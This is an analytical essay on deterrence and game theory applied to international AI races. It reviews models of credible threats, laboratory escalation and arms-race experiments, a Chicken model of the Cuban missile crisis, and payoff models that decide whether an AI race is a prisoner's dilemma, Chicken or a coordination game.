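Schelling thought governments could leave retaliation partly to chance without an actual roulette wheel, because their decisions in a crisis already depend on incomplete evidence, poor communication, and who happens to be in the room. Any confrontation therefore carries some risk that neither side fully controls. A state can raise that risk by, for example, sending troops into a disputed area. It cannot raise it just by announcing that it may or may not retaliate, because the rival can guess that a state still free to choose will prefer to back down. In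 the Deterrence Game, B's retaliation probability of 0.40 therefore has to come from something other than a free choice that B makes after the breakout.

*Deterrence theory* (2010) reports that the political scientist Robert Powell showed that threats relying on accidental war can deter in a perfect equilibrium, which answers the formal objection to them. But the standard example of an accidental war was the First World War, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg found little evidence that events in 1914 had slipped out of control. *Deterrence theory* therefore concludes that such threats do not seem credible after all. That is probably too strong a conclusion to draw from one war. Rivals could still fear an accident that has never happened, although without a clear precedent it is hard to say how much.

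The state that cares more about the outcome may not win a contest in risk, although it is usually expected to tolerate more risk and so prevail. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, models a crisis in which the states lack full information about each other, and finds that the less resolved state sometimes prevails. In the model, some states are more likely to escalate when their opponent is more resolved. A government that demonstrated its resolve could therefore not be sure that this would make its rival more cautious.

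### Reputation, anger and bias

A state may retaliate at a loss so that others will believe its later threats. Suppose that A will break out at every opportunity if B gives way, but will hold back from then on if B retaliates once. Retaliating lowers B's payoff by 0.3 now and raises it from 0.3 to 0.6 in each later encounter. Retaliating is therefore worthwhile if B expects at least one more encounter on average.

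This calculation is optimistic, since one act of retaliation might not convince A for good. It also assumes that B's reputation will be useful later. A nuclear war could leave B with nothing to protect, and a rival with a DSA would have no reason to care what B did last time. Reputation is a more plausible reason to retaliate in clashes that both sides will survive, such as a cut in chip supplies or minor sabotage.

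Leaders might also retaliate even when it does not serve their interests. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott argue that Schelling's account leaves out the people who make the decisions. Without a doomsday machine, an accident does not start a nuclear war until a leader chooses how to respond to it. They quote Powell's objection that a threat that leaves something to chance still relies on an irrational act, and that if this act is implausible, there is nothing to leave to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that an angry, frightened or humiliated person might well commit it.

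A leader may overreact to an accident, lose self-control under provocation, or misread the motives behind something a subordinate or an opponent has done. Because people handle such pressure differently, no leader can be sure what the other will do, and that uncertainty can deter.

*Deterrence theory* defines people as rational if they choose what they prefer, however they came to prefer it. An angry leader who would rather take revenge than give in is therefore still rational, but has different payoffs from the ones in the Chicken table. If A thinks there is at least a 40% chance that B has such a leader, A should hold back.

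Relying on emotion is risky, though. Fear may lead a leader to give way, and anger may lead to retaliation for something the rival did not do. Pauly and McDermott also caution that their argument may not apply outside nuclear crises. If a government learns from a months-old intelligence report that its rival has secretly trained a large model, it may not feel the rage or panic that an attack on its territory would cause.

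### Perfect deterrence theory

Zagare and Kilgour address the problem more directly, by letting the payoffs vary. In their perfect deterrence theory, a threat is credible if the player making it would rather fight than concede, and only some players would. A threat is capable if the rival would rather keep the status quo than fight, and this varies between rivals too. The theory is called "perfect" because it allows only subgame perfect equilibria, or their equivalent when players are uncertain about each other.

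In one of its models, the Unilateral Deterrence Game, Defender is content with the status quo and Challenger wants to change it. The game has up to three moves.

1. Challenger either leaves the status quo alone or makes a demand.
2. If Challenger makes a demand, Defender concedes or resists.
3. If Defender resists, Challenger backs down or holds firm, and holding firm leads to conflict.

The table shows three versions that Zagare analyzes. Each cell gives Challenger's ranking of the outcome, then Defender's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

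| Whose threat is credible? | Status quo | Defender concedes | Challenger backs down | Conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | Status quo |
| Only Challenger's | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | Defender concedes |
| Both sides', but Defender's is not capable | 2, 4 | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 2 | Conflict |

When neither side's threat is credible, backward induction starts with the last move, where Challenger would back down because it ranks backing down at 2 and conflict at 1. Defender foresees this and resists. Challenger foresees both moves and leaves the status quo alone, which it prefers to making a demand and having to withdraw it. Deterrence succeeds even though Defender would rather concede than fight.

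If Challenger would rather fight than back down, the result changes. Challenger would hold firm, so Defender would concede to avoid a conflict. Challenger therefore makes its demand. Deterrence fails in this case because Challenger's threat is credible.

Deterrence can also fail when Defender's threat is credible. If Challenger prefers conflict to the status quo, it makes a demand knowing that Defender will resist. Zagare concludes that a capable threat is necessary for deterrence but not sufficient, and that a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient.

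Unlike the simple version of Chicken, this game gives Challenger (A) a last chance to back down. In the simple version, B can retaliate only by choosing a collision. Here, B can resist and leave the final decision to A. Slantchev calls this relinquishing the initiative, and gives the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 as an example. In an AI race, B might respond to a breakout with a step that becomes disastrous only if A carries on. This would help if A could still stop and preferred stopping to a collision, but not if A had bound itself to continue.

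*Deterrence theory* treats the credibility problem as solved when both sides have credible and capable threats, since restraint is then rational and so would be carrying out any threat. This solution is less secure when the players are uncertain about each other's preferences. Zagare notes that the models with such uncertainty always have an equilibrium in which nobody challenges the status quo, but they usually have others too, and in some of those deterrence can break down completely.

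The theory also changes what makes a threat effective. Zagare argues that the punishment must be severe enough to hurt the target, but that beyond some point making it worse adds nothing and can make the threat harder to believe. In Chicken, by contrast, a worse collision always seems to make deterrence safer. In the running example, B's threat is capable if conflict is worth less than 0.6 to A, because A then prefers restraint to conflict. The threat is credible if conflict is worth more than 0.3 to B, because B then prefers retaliating to giving way. Both conditions hold when conflict is worth between 0.3 and 0.6 to each side.

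Kenny's argument suggests that a rational state would not value a nuclear exchange that highly. But a conflict that both sides have a good chance of escaping could be worth that much to it.

### When retaliation can lead back to restraint

When the chance of winding down, w, is above 0.5, B does better on average by retaliating (worth 0.6w) than by giving way, so its threat is believable even if it doesn't bind itself or lose its temper. This argument is deduced here from the payoffs and is not taken from Brams and Kilgour.

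A better exit also raises the retaliation threshold, but the two effects don't offset each other. This is because when B prefers to retaliate, it always does, and a retaliation probability of 1 is above the threshold for any w below 1.

| Chance of winding down, w | Average value of conflict to each side | Retaliation probability needed to deter A | B's rational response to a breakout | A's best choice |
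|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Give way | Break out |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.53 | Give way | Break out |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.63 | Retaliate | Hold back |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.87 | Retaliate | Hold back |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 | Retaliate | Indifferent |

Deterrence therefore works without prior commitment when w is between 0.5 and 1. Near 0.5, B gains very little by retaliating, so a small miscalculation could lead it to give way. Near 1, A loses very little by breaking out, so it might take the risk if it thought B could fail to notice or respond. With these payoffs, the smaller of the two margins is largest at w = 0.75, where B gains 0.15 by retaliating rather than giving way and A loses 0.15 by breaking out rather than holding back.

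Damage from retaliation makes the condition for B harder to meet. Suppose retaliation costs each side 0.2 whether or not they later escape the conflict. B's expected payoff from retaliating is 0.6w − 0.2, which exceeds 0.3 only if w is above about 0.83. If the damage counts only when they escape, because the value of the worst outcome already includes it, the condition is 0.4w > 0.3, so w must be above 0.75. When damage is certain and costs 0.3 or more, retaliation is not rational for B even if escape is certain.

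Damage helps deter A, as does a settlement that leaves the aggressor worse off. A would then risk a loss by breaking out, even if the conflict were certain to wind down. But B would need more confidence that the conflict would wind down before it was willing to respond.

B's willingness to retaliate depends on what B would get from a settlement, while the strength of the deterrent depends on what A would get. If a settlement restored B to 0.6 but left A with 0.4, B would still retaliate whenever w was above 0.5. At w = 0.8, the threshold for deterring A would be about 0.59, compared with 0.77 if both returned to 0.6. A settlement that let A keep its gains and left B with 0.3 would weaken the deterrent, because B could do no better by fighting than by giving way at once.

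A believable exit could also help B reverse a breakout that had already succeeded. The threat B uses to restore restraint has the same credibility problem as the original threat. If w is above 0.5 and B expects a conflict to end in restraint, B would rather carry out the threat than accept defeat.

This all depends on what the two sides believe about w, the chance of winding down. Suppose A thinks it is 0.4 and assumes that B agrees, while B actually thinks it is 0.7. A expects B to give way, so it breaks out. B expects 0.42 from retaliating and 0.3 from giving way, so it retaliates. A would have avoided this clash if it had known B's estimate. An exit therefore makes a threat more believable only if the potential aggressor knows that its rival expects the exit to work.

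## What have experiments and past crises shown?

A threat of retaliation deters only if people weigh risks roughly as the models assume. Economists have tested related games in the laboratory, and one team has fitted a version of Chicken to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but none of these studies tests the Winding-Down Game itself. In all the experiments below, a collision or an attack is final, so they provide evidence about how rivals get into a conflict but little about how they might get out.

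### Chicken with a build-up

Players in ordinary Chicken decide once, whereas real confrontations usually build up in steps. *Escalation Bargaining* (Chuah, Hoffmann and Larner, 2011) compares the one-shot game with a version that escalates over four rounds. In each round, both players choose whether to back down or carry on. The gap between the winner's payoff and the loser's grows with each round, and the last round has the same payoffs as the one-shot game. The researchers' university reports that hundreds of volunteers played one game or the other in pairs, for small amounts of cash (University of Nottingham, 2011).

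In the one-shot game, 37% of players carried on and "crashed", compared with 79% of those who reached the last round of the escalation game. If these figures count every player who chose to carry on, random pairing would produce a collision in about 14% of one-shot games and 62% of final rounds. Chuah and colleagues report that outcomes bad for both players were significantly more frequent with escalation, which they had not predicted from their analysis of rational play.

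The jump from 37% to 79% is less striking than it looks, because cautious players drop out before the last round. Suppose that 37% of people always carry on, and that each of the others has a 46% chance of backing down in each of the first three rounds. About 79% of the players left in the last round would then be people who always carry on, even if the build-up changed nobody's behaviour. This selection would not raise the share of all pairs that collide, so that share would be a better test of whether the build-up changes behaviour. Larner (2010), presenting an early version of the study, compared the one-shot game with the final round, so selection may explain part of the result.

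A second comparison largely avoids this problem. Some volunteers made each decision as the game unfolded, while others planned their whole strategy beforehand. Chuah, Hoffmann and Larner (2013), in *Elicitation effects in a multi-stage bargaining experiment*, found that the first group made significantly more decisions leading to failure. This fits Pauly and McDermott's argument that leaders under pressure may carry out threats that looked irrational in advance. A government's peacetime plans may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do in a crisis.

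Chuah's explanation is that players get used to small increases in risk that would have alarmed them if they had come all at once. People may also fear losing face if they back down after holding firm several times. In the University of Nottingham's *The long road to nowhere*, Chuah recommends bringing in a third party, who has no earlier stand to defend. This seems sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

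If Chuah is right, a crisis that builds in steps is dangerous even when each step is small. Two governments that answered each other's breaches of an AI agreement with slightly larger ones might reach a point that neither would have accepted at the start. The size of the effect among states is unknown. Volunteers playing for small sums lose little by being stubborn, and governments have advisers who can tell them to stop. The difference between the experiment's two versions is more informative than either percentage, because the players in both faced the same final stakes.

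### Buying weapons under the threat of a first strike

*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) studied deterrence with 228 students at Monash University in Australia. Each pair played for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, both players earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery, and each could buy one weapon for AU$1. The instructions called the weapon a "token". In any round, a player could pay AU$1.50 to strike.

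A strike by the player with more rockets wiped out the other's past earnings, cut its future lottery earnings by 90% and left it unable to strike back. A strike by the player with fewer rockets destroyed only that player. If both had the same number, a strike by either destroyed both.

Striking earned players no money, so purely selfish players who trusted each other to be rational would never strike or buy rockets. The researchers designed the game this way to isolate fear as a motive, and they ran four versions of it.

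| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: players start level and see each other's rockets | 29 | 13 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Hidden: players start level but cannot see each other's rockets | 29 | 3 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| Asymmetry: one player starts half a rocket ahead, and both see the rockets | 30 | 21 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Trade: as in Asymmetry, but the players can also bargain over AU$7 each round | 26 | 7 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

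People did not behave as the theory predicted. They bought rockets in every version, and many struck at a cost to themselves. Among those who bought rockets in the Base and Hidden versions, 82% said they wanted insurance against an attack, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to attack.

Strikes were much rarer when players could not see each other's rockets. In the Base version, a gap opened in 17 pairs, and in 13 of them the player who was ahead struck, usually at once. Nobody struck in the 12 pairs that stayed level throughout. In the Hidden version, gaps opened in 16 pairs, and nobody in them struck. There were three strikes in the other pairs. One was a first-round mistake, and the other two came from players who had bought a rocket every round and whose opponents had done the same.

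Transparency is usually defended because it lets each side check that the other isn't getting ahead, but in this game it also let a player who was ahead see that it could strike safely. Without that information, even a player who had bought every possible rocket had to allow for an opponent who had done the same, in which case a strike would destroy them both.

Secrecy did not slow the arms race, however. Average spending was about the same in the Hidden version as in the Base version, although almost all of it turned out to be unnecessary. The result suggests that secrecy can prevent attacks, but not that it would help two sides wind down a race. Also, a lead in rockets was harmless unless its owner attacked, whereas a hidden lead in AI might be enough to win the race.

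In the experiment, software carried out the retaliation automatically. When two equally armed players were destroyed together, the player who was attacked had not chosen to strike back, so the experiment does not show whether people would retaliate when doing so would leave them worse off. The setup resembles a world in which both sides have a doomsday machine and the only doubt is whether it will work.

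The Asymmetry version was the most violent. Nine of the 30 players with a head start struck in the first round, and 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart. Seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A narrow lead may be more dangerous than a wide one because the leader could soon lose it. But players who kept a wide gap may have been more peaceful to begin with.

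In the Trade version, players received their shares of the AU$7 in any round where they agreed on how to divide it, and a strike ended all later bargaining. They nearly always agreed, usually on an even split. Strikes fell from 70% of pairs to 27%, while spending on rockets hardly changed. The prospect of losing this income seems to have restrained players even when one of them could have attacked safely.

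Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that wiping out a fellow student's earnings differs from destroying a country. They suggest that leaders advised by experts might come closer to the peaceful outcome the theory predicts, but add that even slight doubt about the other side's rationality could prevent it. They also propose adding a button that lets players dismantle rockets. Their experiment had no such button, so players could stop racing but could not disarm.

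### Attacking a rival before it grows stronger

A preventive attack is one made now to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), the same researchers studied such attacks with 230 students in Nanjing, using three main versions of a game between a declining player and a rising one.

The players divide ten tokens in each of two stages. Each time, the rising player makes an offer and the declining player accepts it or fights. If they fight, the game ends, each player loses five tokens and the winner takes 20. In the first stage the declining player has an 80% chance of winning, so it can expect 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens from fighting. By the second stage its chance has fallen to 30%, so it can expect only one.

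The rising player can give away at most ten tokens in the first stage. It can promise more for later, but by then it will have little reason to keep its word, so the declining player should fight at once. If the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage is 70% instead of 80%, it can expect nine tokens from fighting, so an offer of nine or ten should satisfy it. Peace should also be possible at 80% if the computer enforces the rising player's promise, because the rising player can then offer 11 tokens over the two stages.

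| Version | Prediction | Share of games with a first-stage fight |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning, promises not binding | Fight | 56.6% |
| 70% chance of winning, promises not binding | Peace | 41.0% |
| 80% chance of winning, promises binding | Peace | 44.3% |

The theory correctly predicted the direction of the differences but was far off on their size. Binding promises helped less than they could have, partly because rising players offered fewer than 11 tokens in 42% of cases. The declining player fought about 60% of the time after these low offers, compared with about 32% after offers of at least 11.

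In further versions, letting players chat beforehand or keeping the same pairs throughout made fights less common. When fighting cost nine tokens instead of five and the rising player offered as much as it could, fights almost disappeared. Binding promises, communication and a severe penalty for fighting all seem to help. But even when conditions favoured peace, students attacked often enough that a government could not count on a rival to hold back just because attacking would be a mistake.

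### The Cuban missile crisis as Chicken in real time

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and the US Navy began a blockade of the island. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw them.

*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) points out that Khrushchev would probably not have sent missiles to Cuba if he had foreseen that an American threat would make him withdraw them, so the threat's success doesn't fully explain the crisis. Each side was unsure how much the other was willing to risk, and neither fully controlled its own forces. The paper models the crisis as a game of Chicken that lasts up to 13 days, from 16 to 28 October 1962.

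Each day, both sides choose whether to concede or hold firm. If both hold firm, war breaks out with some probability, and otherwise the crisis continues the next day. This is Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, except that the risk rises daily and neither side can adjust it.

Winning is worth 1, conceding alone is worth −1, and both conceding is worth 0. War is worth −C. Each side knows its own C but knows only that the other's is between 0 and 10. Sides with a high C concede early because they fear war most. As the days pass, only tougher opponents remain, as in the last round of the escalation experiment. About one side in ten has a C below 1 and never concedes, because it prefers war to losing.

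The daily risks are informed guesses. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade began, and later at "between one out of three and even". The table shows some of the figures Dixit and colleagues used and the results they calculated.

| Day in October | Assumed risk of war if neither side concedes | Chance that each side concedes | Risk of war that day, if the crisis gets that far |
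|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 22 | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| 24 | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| 26 | 50% | 23% | 30% |
| 27 | 75% | 21% | 46% |
| 28 | 100% | 16% | 71% |

On 27 October, for example, each side holds firm with probability 0.79, so both do with probability 0.62. Multiplying by the assumed 75% chance of war if both hold firm gives a 46% risk of war that day. That assumed chance reaches 100% on the 28th because the planned American attack would have gone ahead if Khrushchev had not conceded.

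The paper puts the cumulative risk of war over the whole crisis at 58%, which the abstract rounds to 60%. But its own daily figures give a risk of about 16% from 16 October onward, because in most runs of the model one side concedes within the first week. The same figures give about 57% for a crisis that has already lasted until the morning of 27 October. A figure near 60% is therefore reasonable as the model's estimate of the risk in the last two days, but much too high for the risk when the crisis began.

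Even the corrected figures depend on inputs that the researchers chose decades later, knowing how events had unfolded. Kennedy was probably estimating the chance that the whole crisis would end in war, whereas the model uses 20% as the risk for a single day. Insiders' estimates also varied widely. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior analyst, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, because they thought American nuclear superiority left Khrushchev no choice but to back down. Ellsberg later decided that senior officials' higher estimates had been right, because those officials knew more about how far they were losing control.

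The model also does not easily explain why the crisis lasted so long. It puts the chance that both sides would still be holding out on 28 October at less than one in a thousand. A side that held out to the end would have to regard nuclear war as only about 1.2 times as bad as conceding. Dixit and colleagues infer that both governments were very hard-line, but they also suggest that the leaders may have underestimated the risk until the last two days. Underestimation seems more believable, and it would mean that the steadily rising risk worked poorly as a warning because the leaders did not see it rising.

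This complicates the advice that Dixit and colleagues draw from the crisis, which is to start small, raise the risk gradually and revise one's estimate of the opponent along the way. Gradual steps give both sides time to reconsider but also, if Chuah is right, to get used to the danger.

Other game theorists dispute the choice of model. Brams, writing in *Plus* magazine, thinks Chicken does not represent the two sides' preferences well. Zagare's survey, *A game-theoretic history of the Cuban missile crisis*, finds earlier explanations incomplete or deficient, including Brams's and those in Schelling's style.

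### How the two sides stepped back

The danger came partly from people neither leader controlled. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba because a local commander had read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025) also traces part of the danger to the moment when military units leave their peacetime routines to deploy in a crisis.

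Luck also played a part. Dixit and colleagues retell the historian Serhii Plokhy's account of a Soviet submarine that had surfaced near the blockade line. American aircraft dropped flares, and the captain, thinking he was under attack, ordered his crew to dive and prepare a nuclear torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside because a signalman had got stuck in the hatchway with his searchlight. Arkhipov saw an American destroyer signalling an apology and told the captain, who cancelled the order.

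Both leaders also looked for a way out. The Soviet leadership decided on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war, though the Americans did not know this. Soviet ships carrying missiles stopped or turned back, and the US Navy let a tanker through the blockade without boarding it. Khrushchev and Kennedy exchanged private letters while their governments traded accusations in public.

On 27 October, Kennedy offered to promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and bombers under inspection. He also offered to remove American missiles from Turkey within months, as long as the Soviets kept that part secret. The missiles in Turkey were obsolete and the Americans already wanted to replace them, so giving them up was a small military loss. Khrushchev seems to have decided to withdraw before Kennedy's letter reached him, so it is hard to say how much the offer mattered.

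The daily game does not allow such a bargain, because if one side concedes, the other wins. In the game, a concession also ends the danger immediately and with certainty. But after Khrushchev's announcement, work at the missile sites continued for a few days, and the American military chiefs still wanted to attack. Inspection proved difficult, the Soviets tried to keep their bombers in Cuba, and the two sides did not settle the terms until 20 November.

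Dixit and colleagues stress that whoever raises the risk must be able to "go into reverse" quickly once the other side complies. If Khrushchev had believed that Kennedy could not restrain his generals, he would have seen nothing to gain by giving in. Similarly, if a government sabotaged a rival's AI project to force it back into an agreement, the rival would have little reason to return unless it believed that the sabotage would then stop.

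The Cuban missile crisis is a single case, and scholars can study it partly because it ended well. It shows that two governments can step back from an escalating confrontation even after losing some control of it. The superpowers never went to war with each other over Cuba, so the crisis provides no direct evidence about w, the chance of winding down.

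## Is an AI race a game of chicken, a prisoner's dilemma or something else?

Game theorists disagree about whether the Cuban missile crisis was a game of Chicken, and they have the same disagreement about AI races. The answer affects how far the Deterrence Game and the Winding-Down Game apply to AI, since both start from Chicken's payoffs. An AI race is usually called a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic scenarios about AI safety, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and brinkmanship with Chicken.

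The convention is open to question because an AI race may end in a disaster that harms the winner as much as the loser. Which game the race is can depend on how likely and how bad the players think that disaster would be.

### Two comparisons that settle the question

Let r be the value of mutual restraint and m the value of a mutual race, as in the arms-race models above. Let t be the value of racing alone and s the value of stopping while the rival races. Each player compares t with r to decide what to do if the rival holds back, and m with s to decide what to do if the rival races.

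| | Rival races: better to race too (m > s) | Rival races: better to stop (s > m) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival holds back: better to race (t > r)** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **Rival holds back: better to hold back (r > t)** | Coordination game | Pausing is always best |

When players are tempted to break out, whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or Chicken depends only on whether m or s is larger, as in the earlier payoff tables.

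In a coordination game, each player wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual restraint. This game is also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium without any threat, but so is a mutual race.

The table leaves out the case game theorists call Deadlock, in which both players would rather race together than hold back together (m > r). There is no dilemma in this case, because neither player wants mutual restraint.

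### Changing the risk and the prize

*Claim*, a short forum post, presents a simple model of two equally capable developers deciding whether to race, where racing may cause an existential catastrophe. The type of game can change within this model. The post compares a race that carries one shared chance of catastrophe with a race in which each developer adds a separate chance. Its author warned that the results had not been checked carefully, so the figures below are new calculations from the same kind of payoffs.

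Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0, winning safely is worth 25, losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth −5, and a catastrophe is worth −100. Each racing project has a separate chance q of causing a catastrophe. If both race and neither causes one, each is equally likely to win.

| q | Race alone (t) | Both hold back (r) | Stop alone (s) | Both race (m) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | 0 | −14.5 | −10.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
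| 16% | 5.0 | 0 | −20.2 | −22.4 | Chicken |
| 25% | −6.3 | 0 | −28.8 | −38.1 | Pausing is always best |

At 10%, a state whose rival is racing does better by racing too, because the chance of winning is worth the added danger. At 16%, a second racer adds so much danger that the state would rather lose than join in, although it would still race if the rival held back. At 25%, racing isn't worth the risk even for a state with no competitor.

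In symbols, let W be the value of winning, L the loss from being beaten, and D the damage from a catastrophe. Mutual racing becomes the worst outcome when

q > (W + L) / (2D + W − L)

and mutual restraint becomes stable without threats when

q ≥ W / (W + D)

The game is Chicken if q is above the first value and below the second. In the next table, the damage stays at 100 and the other payoffs vary.

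| Value of winning | Value of losing | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Mutual restraint stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | 1–7% | 7–9% | Above 9% |
| 25 | −5 | 5–14% | 14–20% | Above 20% |
| 100 | −5 | 18–36% | 36–50% | Above 50% |
| 25 | −25 | Below 20% | Never | Above 20% |

In the top three rows, the game is Deadlock when the risk is below the prisoner's dilemma range. A bigger prize raises every boundary, so players who expect more from winning need to see more danger before they stop.

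In the bottom row, losing is bad enough that the game is never Chicken. With a prize of 25, this happens once the payoff from losing falls below about −17. A player who stopped while the other raced would then rather join the race, at least until the risk is high enough to make restraint stable. In this row, the game is a coordination game when the risk is between 20% and 25%, and pausing is always best above 25%.

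All of this assumes that a second racer adds danger. If the two share a single chance of disaster, m exceeds s by (1 − q)(W + L)/2, which is always positive, so the game can never be Chicken. A single chance makes sense if the first superintelligence can stop every later one, because then only its safety matters. If a losing project's AI could also escape control, it makes sense to give each project a separate chance of disaster.

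A second racer might also make the first racer's project more dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race leaves less time for research on keeping AI under control, draws resources away from it, and makes cooperation on safety harder. Suppose the risk stays at 10% for a project racing alone but rises to 15% for each project when both race. In the first example, m then falls from −10.9 to −20.5, below the −14.5 for stopping, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes Chicken.

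### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two equally matched countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, a US research organisation. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risks. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI. That country gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B, which includes the benefits of adopting the technology later.

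If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country at the baseline pace is first with probability x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which stands for risks such as misuse, loss of control or war.

A country that accelerates alone improves its expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

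(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game when c is larger. Abraham and colleagues conclude that two countries which both think the advantage of being first outweighs the risk will both accelerate, and that restraint becomes a stable possibility if both come to think the opposite. Even then, each would accelerate if it expected the other to.

For example, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, so that accelerating alone gains 24 before subtracting the cost. The bottom row of the table changes the model so that a mutual race is more dangerous than one side accelerating alone.

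| Cost of acceleration | Accelerate alone | Both at baseline | Baseline alone | Both accelerate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74 | 60 | 26 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 54 | 60 | 6 | 30 | Coordination game |
| 10 if one accelerates, 40 if both do | 74 | 60 | 26 | 20 | Chicken |

Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken in an appendix and call its conditions generally unrealistic for AGI. They say it could arise if the slower country were more likely to come first, and either coming second were worth more than coming first or c were negative. Under the model's own payoffs, only a negative c can work, which would mean that reckless development benefits everyone.

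That does seem unrealistic, but it follows from the assumption that one accelerating country causes all the risk. Once a rival has accelerated, joining it adds no risk, so a country always does better by joining. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the game would change if a catastrophe were more likely when both countries accelerated than when only one did. In the example, the game becomes Chicken when the second country's acceleration adds a loss of more than 24, compared with 10 for the first. This is a demanding condition, though not an absurd one if a neck-and-neck race leads to war.

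AGI development also continues under "Baseline", and each country has an even chance of being the one that builds it. The model therefore compares a careful race with a reckless one, and it may make restraint look easier than it would be under an agreement that stopped both programmes.

A longer version of the model has many rounds, and in each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p. Until it arrives, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If one accelerates, both accelerate from the next round onward. When the interim returns are the same at either pace, the condition for restraint simplifies to

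c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

A breakout now gives an advantage only if AGI arrives before the rival responds. With the figures above and c = 10, restraint can last if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 42%. Higher interim returns from careful development make restraint easier to sustain. The punishment is credible because a country in this model prefers to accelerate once its rival has done so, but it works only if the country notices the breakout within one round.

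### When a moratorium serves each state's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a self-interested state preferred a moratorium on ASI. They model two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, which may differ in capability. Each chooses to pause or race.

Winning safely is worth 1. In a winner-takes-all race, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. C is therefore how many times larger the gap between defeat and catastrophe is than the gap between defeat and victory. Only the winner's choice affects safety. The winner can cause a catastrophe only if it raced, and then does so with probability q. Roussel and colleagues set q at 15%, based on surveys in which many AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

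Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Racing against a rival that pauses raises this chance by an amount that depends on B = q/σ, where σ measures technological uncertainty. A state pauses in response to a pausing rival if

C ≥ (1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/q − 1

It pauses even if its rival races when

C ≥ (1 − P)(1 − q)(e^B − 1)/q − 1

If losing means less than total defeat, the part of each formula before the final −1 shrinks in proportion. The table gives the thresholds these formulas produce for two evenly matched states in the three settings the paper maps.

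| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty σ | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.59. Between 1.59 and 8.86, they are in a coordination game, which Roussel and colleagues call the "Trust" world. Above 8.86, each state pauses whatever the other does. Both thresholds are lower when the winner gains less of an advantage. They are also lower when uncertainty is greater, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

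A lead can produce a different result. Suppose σ is 0.1, the winner takes all, and the Frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the Frontrunner pauses even though the Laggard races. The Frontrunner's lead is large enough to let it be careful, while the Laggard has little hope of winning without taking risks. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Subversion". If C is above 3.56, the Laggard pauses too.

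This outcome resembles the equilibria of Chicken in which one side races and the other pauses, but the Laggard here would race whatever the Frontrunner did. In true Chicken, each state would race if its rival paused and pause if its rival raced. Under the formulas, that is possible only if C is negative, meaning that the states would prefer a catastrophe to total defeat. As in the RAND model, a second racer adds no separate chance of disaster, so a mutual race is rarely bad enough to make pausing attractive.

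The thresholds are only as reliable as the inputs. If q were 5% instead of 15%, C would have to reach about 2.9 rather than 1.59 before evenly matched states could sustain a pause. The "moratorium" is also unusually attractive, because someone still wins when both states pause and the result is perfectly safe. Under a real ban, neither state would get ASI while the ban lasted, and safety would not be guaranteed once it ended.

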